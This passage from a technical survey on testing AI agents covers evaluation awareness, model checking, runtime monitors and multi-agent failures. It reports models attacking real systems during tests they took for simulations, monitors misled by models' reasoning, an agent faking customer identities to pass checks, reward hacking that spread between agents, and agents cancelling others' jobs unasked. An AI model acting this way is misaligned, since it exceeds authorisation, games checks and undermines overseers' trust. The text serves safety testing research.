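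Freezing the deployed agent's memory would avoid the problem, but it would also remove the agent's ability to carry knowledge from one day to the next, which is often why people want the agent. A compromise is to let the memory change but freeze the parts that turn decisions into actions. Correcting a bad memory can also be difficult, because the old and new versions may both remain in storage and the agent may be unable to tell which is valid.

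### A simulation that was connected to the world

Testers can also be wrong about the test environment. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe.

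Anthropic had not anticipated such behaviour in its tests before release, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. In ISO 21448's terms, this was an unknown hazardous scenario, and Anthropic has since added it to its tests. Proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but not every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

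Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that everything around them was simulated, but later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted the runs from various points, edited the evidence in front of the model, and found that two models had made similar mistakes for different reasons. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

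### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Unlike a brake, a language model may notice signs that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that its actions will have no consequences.

Anthropic found evidence of the second pattern when it re-enacted the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computer systems were real but decided the people it met were bots or actors. The two newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion.

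This pattern doesn't prove that recognising a test caused the harm. A model already inclined to continue may write that the situation is fake to justify continuing, and the restarted runs suggest that Mythos 5 did something like this. Anthropic is also cautious about the rates, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use, and the models were correct that they were in a simulation.

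Even if the stated beliefs were reliable, the overall rate would be a poor guide to real use. Let s be the share of situations that a model takes for a test, and let h₁ and h₂ be its rates of harm when it does and doesn't take the situation for a test. Its overall rate is then

s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂.

Suppose a model takes 90 of 150 simulated runs for tests and does harm in 45 of those 90, but in none of the other 60. The measured rate of harm is 30%. In real use, the model may take a far smaller share of situations for tests, so its rate of harm when it doesn't suspect a test matters most. Only 60 runs provide evidence about that rate, and 60 runs without harm are compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. If the model often mistakes real situations for simulations, as Mythos 5 appeared to, its rate of harm in use could be higher still.

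A model's claim to be in a simulation can also mislead the software that checks its behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident when it could read the model's reasoning. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Testers can partly address this problem by running two versions of a task that differ only in how realistic they look. If the model behaves the same way in both, recognizing the test probably has little effect on how it handles that task. If its behavior differs, the more realistic version is the better guide to how it would act outside a test, but even that version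 may contain clues the testers missed, such as messages from supposed colleagues that read as though a language model wrote them.

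## What can mathematical proof and runtime checks add?

Even after an agent passes many tests, most of the situations it could meet remain untested. Engineers can sometimes prove that its decision rules never lead to certain actions in the situations the proof covers. They can also add a component that checks the agent's actions during operation and blocks dangerous ones.

### Following every path

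*Model checking* is an automatic way to prove that a system obeys a rule. Suppose a simplified delivery robot can be in four places, can believe the bridge is open, believe it is closed or not know, and has a full or a low battery. It has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. A program called a model checker starts from the robot's first state, works out every state that could come next, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If the rule "never drive onto a bridge you believe is closed" holds in all the states and moves it finds, the checker has proved the rule for this model. If the rule fails, the checker prints the events that led to the failure.

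For example, the robot might choose the bridge, stop to deal with a battery warning, learn during the stop that the bridge has closed, and then resume its old plan anyway. Testers could run the robot for years without seeing this happen. A model checker finds this sequence because it tries every order of events.

The number of states grows quickly, so in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verify only the part of an agent that makes decisions. In their designs, a conventional control system handles continuous quantities such as speed and pressure, while a separate program makes decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A translation layer between them turns measurements into beliefs. For example, it turns a drop in fuel pressure into the belief "this thruster is broken".

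The translation layer's code shows every belief it could pass to the agent. The model checker can therefore leave out the physical world and, each time the agent acts, try every combination of beliefs the agent might receive next. It runs the agent's actual decision code rather than a simplified copy, which might behave differently.

One of their agents is a cruise control with four possible incoming beliefs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Dennis and colleagues proved that

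□(accelerate → B safe),

where □ means "at all times" and B means "the agent believes". In words, the car accelerates only when it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

Model checking also exposed errors that earlier tests, in simulation and on physical hardware, had missed in a program for satellites that fly in formation. One involved a thruster that reported a second fault after the agent had repaired it. With no thruster failures, the checker covered 33 states in 10 seconds to prove that the satellite would come to believe it was in position. This proof assumed that the control system always supplied a plan and that the plan always worked. When any of the three thrusters could fail, the checker had to cover 16,609 states to prove a weaker result, that the satellite would come to believe either that it was in position or that a thruster was broken. That took 1 hour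 and 19 minutes on a laptop.

### A believed distance and a real one

The cruise-control proof leaves open whether the distance really is safe. Dennis and colleagues took their safety condition from Loos and colleagues, who had separately proved that it prevents collisions. Leaving out reaction time, two cars travelling at speed v need a gap of more than

v²/(2b) − v²/(2B),

where b is the braking that the rear car can rely on and B is the hardest braking of the car in front. At 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, this is 90 − 56 = 34 metres. If worn brakes have reduced b to 4 without the software registering it, the car needs 56 metres. At a distance of 40 metres it would believe that it was safe and might accelerate, as the theorem allows.

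The Uber car's wrong predictions of the pedestrian's path were the same kind of problem. An agent proven never to choose an action it believes to be unsafe could also have driven on.

Dennis and colleagues accept this gap deliberately. They argue that nobody can prove what will happen in the real world, and that a proof about a detailed model of it hides assumptions from users. They prefer to prove what the agent will do given its beliefs, then state separately what must be true for those beliefs to be correct. For a search robot on a nine-square grid, they proved that it will find a trapped person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. Without the last condition the proof fails, because the person could crawl into a square the robot has already searched.

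This kind of proof can rule out some faults of selection, and leaves perception to other tests.

### Proving a plan before carrying it out

Dennis and colleagues' method needs a decision-maker written as explicit beliefs and plans, and a language model has none that a checker can read. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the model write a plan in a small programming language before it acts. An automatic verifier then checks that the plan gives every tool valid inputs, can't get stuck and obeys the rules on every path.

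Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking if the customer hasn't yet flown. A model might write a plan that looks up the booking, calculates its age and cancels if the age is 24 hours or less. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has flown, and the model has to repair it. The verifier treats "24 or less" and "more than 24" as two logical conditions instead of trying each number of hours, which avoids much of the branching that slowed the satellite proofs.

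The model can also build plans from standard procedures that He and colleagues have already verified. With these, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted number of attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The proofs still assume that the tools behave as described, so a verified plan can cancel the wrong ticket if the booking system returns the wrong date.

### How often will the belief be wrong?

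An ordinary model checker treats a sensor error that occurs once a year the same as one that occurs every minute. *Probabilistic model checking* assigns a probability to each branch and calculates the chance of reaching a bad state.

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a road, and a car is approaching on 10% of occasions. The robot takes two readings and crosses only if both are clear. Otherwise it waits and starts again. Each reading has a 2% chance of missing a car that is there and a 2% chance of reporting one that isn't. If these errors are independent, the chance that an attempt ends in a dangerous crossing is

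0.1 × 0.02² = 0.00004,

and the chance that it ends in a safe one is 0.9 × 0.98² ≈ 0.8644. In the remaining 13.56% of cases, the robot waits and is back where it began. The probability x that it eventually crosses in front of a car therefore satisfies

x = 0.00004 + 0.1356x,

which gives x ≈ 0.000046, or one dangerous crossing in 21,600. For a larger system, a probabilistic model checker solves one such equation for every state.

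| Assumption about missed cars | Dangerous crossings |
|---|---|
| 2% of readings, independent errors | 1 in 21,600 |
| 10% of readings, independent errors | 1 in 865 |
| 2% of readings, both readings always fail together | 1 in 433 |

If the sensor misses cars five times as often as assumed, the danger is 25 times as high, because both readings have to fail. The assumption that the two readings fail independently matters even more. Low sun could blind the camera during both, and the second would then add no protection.

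The calculation is still useful. To demonstrate a rate of 1 in 21,600 directly, testers would need about 65,000 crossings without a dangerous one. They would need far fewer trials to measure how often single readings and pairs of readings miss a car, as long as those trials include low sun.

*ProbGuard* (2025) applies this idea while an agent is running. It estimates the probabilities from 30 recorded runs of each task, then intervenes when a violation becomes too likely. Thirty runs is a small sample, since an event that never occurred in them could still have a probability of about 10%. Caution can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In a setting that put safety first, a household agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks.

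### A simple controller on standby

*Runtime assurance* limits what the complex part of an agent can do, instead of proving that part correct. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, a learned or otherwise complex controller normally runs the machine, with a much simpler controller that engineers can verify as a backup. A *runtime monitor* switches to the backup before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can recover.

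A filter intervenes more gently by altering the proposed action. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of one on a modified F-16 fighter. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The current state is safe if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and end in a condition it can maintain. As the aircraft nears the edge of the set of safe states, the filter blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. A human was flying, so the tests are only indirect evidence about filtering an autonomous agent's commands.

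*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a system always acts safely under two main conditions. Any action that passes the monitor's check must actually be safe, and a safe fallback must always be available. The proof is that the system either carries out an action that passed the check, which is safe by the first condition, or uses the fallback, which is safe by the second. The proof does not depend on the quality of the complex controller, so all the difficulty lies in meeting the two conditions.

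### A delivery robot that left its path

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a real delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They first calculated the states from which a simple steering controller was certain to recover. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the controller. During a run, the monitor predicted the robot's next state and switched to the simple controller if that state was outside the recoverable region.

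In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering in thousands of runs, and the robot never strayed more than a metre. They then injected faults into the physical robot as it drove in circles.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Interventions in which the robot broke the limit | Largest deviation |
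|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof was correct for its equations, but the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A longer look-ahead compensated for these effects, but Jäger and colleagues chose its length by experiment, so the evidence for the physical robot is now statistical. If the interventions are independent, 70 without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

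The monitor used little of the 50-millisecond control period, taking 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most. When a neural network drove the robot along an urban track, the simple controller took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. There were only three such runs, and none without the monitor for comparison, so they don't establish how many violations the monitor prevented.

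Other systems lose more performance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small drone had to fly a vertical loop below a ceiling. A safety layer added after training kept the drone below the ceiling every time, but it followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately than a drone trained with the layer in place. However, the drone trained with the layer was never safe once the researchers removed the layer.

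### Blocking a language model's actions

For a language-model agent, a monitor can check each tool call before it takes effect. The approach of He and colleagues combines such a monitor with their verified plans. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan to find another way to proceed. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed without a monitor | Of all tasks, completed without a monitor or a violation | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
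|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

Across the three sets of tasks, the agent committed 62 violations without a monitor and none with Soteria. Soteria enforced the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so this result is not very surprising. It is more informative that the agent completed a larger share of the airline and retail service tasks with Soteria than without it. In the third set, however, it completed only 8 of 43 tasks with Soteria, compared with 13 without it, which would be a loss for a user who didn't mind the violations.

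The monitor provided most of the protection. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with a verified plan built from standard procedures. Adding the monitor eliminated all 12 and raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking actions can improve success, because a forbidden action may silently corrupt records that the agent needs later.

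*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for two small open models, each checked by a second copy of itself. The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. After a refusal, the agents rarely found a permitted alternative.

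The 94% figure also overstates the protection. It comes from retail tasks in which one model often invented customer details to get past an identity check. In one run, the model entered "John Doe" and a made-up postcode, and the shop's system accepted them. An audit found invented details in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, so the checker must have approved most of them. A conventional program could catch invented identifiers by requiring each one to come from the customer or from an earlier search.

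### Rules that a program can check

A monitor can enforce only rules that someone has written down. With help from a language model, He and colleagues spent a few hours writing the 24 to 41 formulas they needed for each set of tasks. When they audited the results, they still found wrong and missing rules. Their rules cover things a program can check, such as whether a search came before a refund, but there is no such test for an instruction like "Treat a distressed customer considerately."

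Blocking also can't make an agent do something it has left undone. If an agent must reread a file after changing it, a monitor can't enforce this by refusing the change, because the duty arises only afterwards. Soteria handles such duties by checking the plan in advance and looking for unfinished duties at the end.

### What the monitor can see

A monitor that relies on the same faulty perception as the agent will miss the resulting mistakes. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a separate laser-based obstacle detector whose limits they can calculate. It is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software.

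Suppose k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres. The detector is then certain to find a standing adult from more than 100 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from at most

√(2 × 7 × 10) ≈ 11.8 metres per second,

or about 26 mph, even with no reaction time. If the guarantee has to include people lying on the road, the car must drive more slowly than that.

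A monitor's predictions can also become less accurate when the agent changes. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim of zero violations in a simulated balancing task, after a corrected evaluation showed violations on about 14% of steps. The filter allowed for prediction errors up to a margin set from data collected under one policy. As the agent learned new policies, the share of errors within a fixed margin varied from 0.3% to 95%.

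### A fallback that is itself safe

Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier system whose only response to a missed obstacle was a full stop. That may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous in fast traffic, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Detecting a problem also doesn't determine the right response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects a car's brakes getting weaker. The car could brake earlier from then on, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, and somebody has to decide which response is right and verify it.

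A fallback can cause harm, as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two simple controllers, one that could recover from larger deviations and one that was faster. With a half-second look-ahead, each kept the robot within its limit when used alone. All three violations occurred when the monitor could switch between the two controllers.

Software agents need fallbacks too. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and the monitor then blocks the replacement booking because the fare is above the permitted limit. Every action the agent took was allowed, but the customer has no ticket. It would be safer for the agent to confirm that a permitted replacement is available before cancelling. Testers can look for such problems by blocking the agent at each step of a task in turn and checking what situation the customer is left in.

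## How are groups of agents and emergent behaviour tested?

Suppose two delivery robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides at the same moment. Each has passed every test on its own, including one for giving way. If something is coming through a door, the robot backs up a metre, waits three seconds and tries again. Both robots follow this rule, so they keep backing up, waiting and moving forward at the same time until their batteries run out. If either had met a person instead, the person would have walked through and the robot would have gone through afterwards.

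The robots block each other because they follow the same rule at the same time, so a random choice would separate them. Suppose each robot goes ahead with probability q in each round and otherwise gives way, and both stop and start again if both go ahead. The chance that exactly one of them goes is

2q(1 − q),

which is zero for robots that always give way and highest, at one half, when q = 0.5. The chance that they are still blocked after ten rounds is then about one in a thousand.

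Language-model agents get into similar standoffs. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) places five copies of a model around a table with a fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When all agents acted at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, while agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%. These are older models, but preventing deadlock didn't require a better one. Gemini didn't deadlock in any of 20 runs when even-numbered agents were instructed to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left. Three rounds of messages before each action had the same effect, but a single round hardly helped.

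### What decentralisation and emergence mean

A group is decentralised if no single component receives all the information and chooses all the actions. In a fully centralised group, one policy π takes every agent's observations o and picks every agent's action a:

(a₁, …, aₙ) = π(o₁, …, oₙ).

In a fully decentralised group, each agent has its own policy and acts on its own observations, including any messages it has received, so aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ). Many systems fall between this and central control, such as a team whose manager assigns the work but doesn't see all of it. Computing the best decentralised plan is much harder than computing the best central one.

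"Emergent" has several meanings, but testers can define it relative to a set of tests. A property of a group is emergent relative to tests of individual members if it depends on how the members interact and even complete and correct results from those tests don't show whether the group has it. The standoff at the doorway fits this definition. A robot that waits for a random time and one that always waits for three seconds could pass the same solo tests, but only two robots of the second kind would block each other for ever. The standoff is not emergent relative to tests of pairs, because a tester who put two robots at a doorway would see it.

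Emergence is therefore different from complexity. The rule at the doorway fits in one sentence, whereas a route planner may have a million lines of code, yet all its faults may appear when the robot is alone. Emergence also differs from an ordinary integration fault. If one robot sends distances in feet and the other reads them as metres, one of them has broken an agreed specification, and an engineer can find out which. At the doorway both robots follow the specification, so the rule itself has to change. This distinction is less clear for language-model agents. Richard and colleagues point out that the interface between two such agents is text that one writes during the run and the other interprets, so testers have no fixed specification to check it against.

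### Forty-five pairs, 1,013 groups

Ten agents form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Testing every pair would expose the standoff, but some failures need three agents or more. Each agent can be in or out of a group, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Without the empty group and the ten groups of one,

2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013

groups of two or more remain. Twenty agents form only 190 pairs but more than a million groups.

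The connections between agents add further cases. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not exchange messages, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible networks. If the agents are interchangeable and all connected in the same way, the 1,013 groups differ only in size, which leaves nine cases, from two agents to ten. Agents that keep memories stop being interchangeable once they have had different experiences.

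Richard and colleagues suggest treating the framework, connections between agents and coordination rules as test factors, and covering their combinations with few tests. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that failures in groups of agents depend on only a few such factors. Random variation is another obstacle. In a review they cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

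### How sound parts make an unsound whole

Richard and colleagues describe four ways a group of agents can fail even when each member passed its tests. One is emergence within the system, where the group behaves in a way that testers can't trace to any one member. Another is joint inconsistency, where outputs contradict each other even though each is valid on its own. For example, three agents might plan supplies, strikes and surveillance for one military operation. Each plan is sound, but they assume different positions and times for the same units, and the contradiction appears only when another agent combines the plans.

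The remaining pathways are propagation, in which an error gains authority as agents repeat it, and configuration, the effect of how the agents are connected. A simple calculation shows how closely these two are related. Suppose each agent passes its conclusions to d others, and each recipient adopts an error with probability a. One mistaken agent misleads ad others on average, those mislead (ad)² more, and so on. If a = 0.3 and d = 2, then ad = 0.6, and the error reaches an average of

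1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents,

including the first. If d = 4, then ad = 1.2, and the error can spread through much of the group. The agents are equally likely to adopt an error in both cases. The calculation ignores overlap between recipients, which would slow the spread.

An attacker can also combine agents to get unsafe outputs that each would rarely produce alone. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time by using either model alone.

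Hammond and colleagues instead classify failures by the relationship between the agents, as miscoordination, conflict or collusion (cited in Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning AI Teams*). The robots at the doorway miscoordinate, because both would be better off if either went first. Agents with opposed goals can come into conflict, and colluding agents cooperate at the expense of somebody outside the group. Testers can alter a correct message, or replay a bad one from an earlier run, to plant faults of the 14 types that Cemri and colleagues identified. This covers only types of failure that somebody has already recorded.

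### Cheating that spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. The only way to pass it was to cheat, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input, which the agent's instructions forbade. Agents in teams could read a shared record of earlier submissions, in which an automatic check marked submissions as accepted if they passed the tests.

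Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore weren't emergent, because a single agent with that instruction was enough to produce them.

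The spread did depend on interaction. When Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Catching a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. When the record showed that it had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

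Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On one problem, without warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The adoption probability a from the earlier calculation therefore varies too much between problems and models for testers to measure it once and reuse it. The experiments also give little evidence of how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work, since every problem contained an impossible test and Vaid planted most of the first cheats.

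### A danger that was nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Nobody could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged all the others at $500 each, the average would be

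(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The teams gave up more safety to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model with a small gap on one task can have a large gap on another.

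Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers who each owned one module were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix a danger they found outside their own module. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column compares only runs that matched on whether any agent tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

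| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team | Improvement among runs with the same three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. But a language model labelled the three behaviours in each run after learning how the run had turned out. It had to support each label with a quotation, but knowing the result could still have made the agents in safe runs look more responsible. The link between these behaviours and safety was also weaker in the news task. The safety lead result is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned one agent to check the whole program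 and safety improved. Combining a lead with a specification worked most reliably across both tasks, while having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. All the models were Anthropic's.

### One agent for everybody, or one each

The programmers shared an employer, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people who need the same resource. They compared teams in which each person had their own agent against a single coordinator that received all the requests. The first two rows of the table give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The last row gives the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

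| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

A coordinator's extra information doesn't explain the whole gap. In the clinic, some callers split the facts about a patient among different agents. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, one agent had all the facts by the end but still hadn't made the booking. In the computing task, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

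In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips. Someone's special request was usually sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of Opus 5's failed cases then succeeded. When the failed cases were rerun without the check, 46% succeeded, so the check accounts for only about 27 points of the improvement and chance accounts for the rest.

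### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its driverless cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

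According to Waymo's figures in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 cars in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a city worker who called Waymo's emergency line spent 53 minutes on the call, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

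A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensible requests can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, each of whom answers one request a minute. On an ordinary day, a moving car asks for help in 1% of minutes, so the workers receive about eight requests a minute and keep up. In a power cut, the rate rises to 10%, and 80 requests arrive in the first minute. The queue grows until only 200 cars are still moving, because they make 200 × 0.1 = 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the workers can answer. The other 600 cars each wait about 600 / 20 = 30 minutes. A rate of 2% would have caused no lasting backlog. A test of one car at one traffic light without power can't reveal this threshold, and Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages.

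The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

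Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but testing the fix would have to involve the whole fleet. The city wants companies to rehearse emergencies with public agencies, on paper and, where necessary, on the road.

### Requirements for the whole group

Tests of a group need requirements that refer to the group. "Nobody blocks a doorway for more than 30 seconds" applies to all the robots together, unlike "each robot gives way", and the two robots at the start would fail it. The time limit is important because, as Winikoff (2012) notes in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, a requirement to achieve something "eventually" may be too weak, since users want it reasonably soon. Such a requirement can also be too strong, because a delivery may be impossible if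 a key bridge is closed.

One number is rarely enough. In the computing task of Paliskara and colleagues, some agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, and runs in which this happened usually scored higher. A tester who measured only the total value would have favoured that behaviour. Paliskara and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the users benefited. If user i achieves a share xᵢ of what they wanted, the Jain index for n users is

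J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)].

It is 1 if everyone does equally well. If one of four users gets everything, it is 1/4.

Sifakis and colleagues consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to assess a whole system of autonomous agents. Simulations have to include events that affect many agents at once. Moylan (2020) observes in *Never feed it after midnight* that human drivers react differently to the same conditions, which reduces the overall effect, whereas identical vehicles all react alike. A simulated power cut should therefore affect every car in the fleet, along with the remote workers and the telephone line.

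Testers should count simulated fleets more carefully than simulated cars. Suppose they simulate ten fleets of 200 cars, and the correlation between cars in the same fleet is only 0.1. The 2,000 results are then worth about

2,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 96

independent ones. More fleets would help much more than larger ones, but they can be expensive. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each, with a team of Opus 5 agents, takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

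### Proofs that hold for any number

When agents follow simple rules, engineers can sometimes check a small group and prove that the result holds for every larger group. Suppose robots move one at a time, and each may enter a doorway only if all the others are outside, looking and entering in a single step. A model checker can verify that two robots are never inside together.

Suppose two robots were inside together in some run with 50 robots. If we delete the other 48 from the record of that run, the remaining two could still have made all their moves, because removing robots can't make "every other robot is outside" false. The shortened record is therefore a possible run of two robots that ends with both inside, which the model checker has ruled out. So the rule is safe for 50 robots and, by the same argument, for any other number.

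The group size at which checking can stop is called a cut-off, and it depends on the rule. Suppose instead that a robot may enter if at least one robot outside waves it through. Two robots are still safe, because once one is inside, the other has nobody to wave to it. With three, robot A can enter when B waves, and B can follow when C waves. Deleting C from this run would make B's move impossible, so the earlier argument fails. Engineers therefore have to derive the cut-off from the form of the rule rather than infer it from a few small groups that passed.

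Some proofs don't rely on a small case. In the classic solution to the problem of the forks, designers number the forks and make each agent pick up the lower-numbered of its two forks first. If a circle of agents were all waiting for each other, each would hold one fork and be waiting for a higher-numbered one. The numbers would have to rise all the way round the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible with any number of agents.

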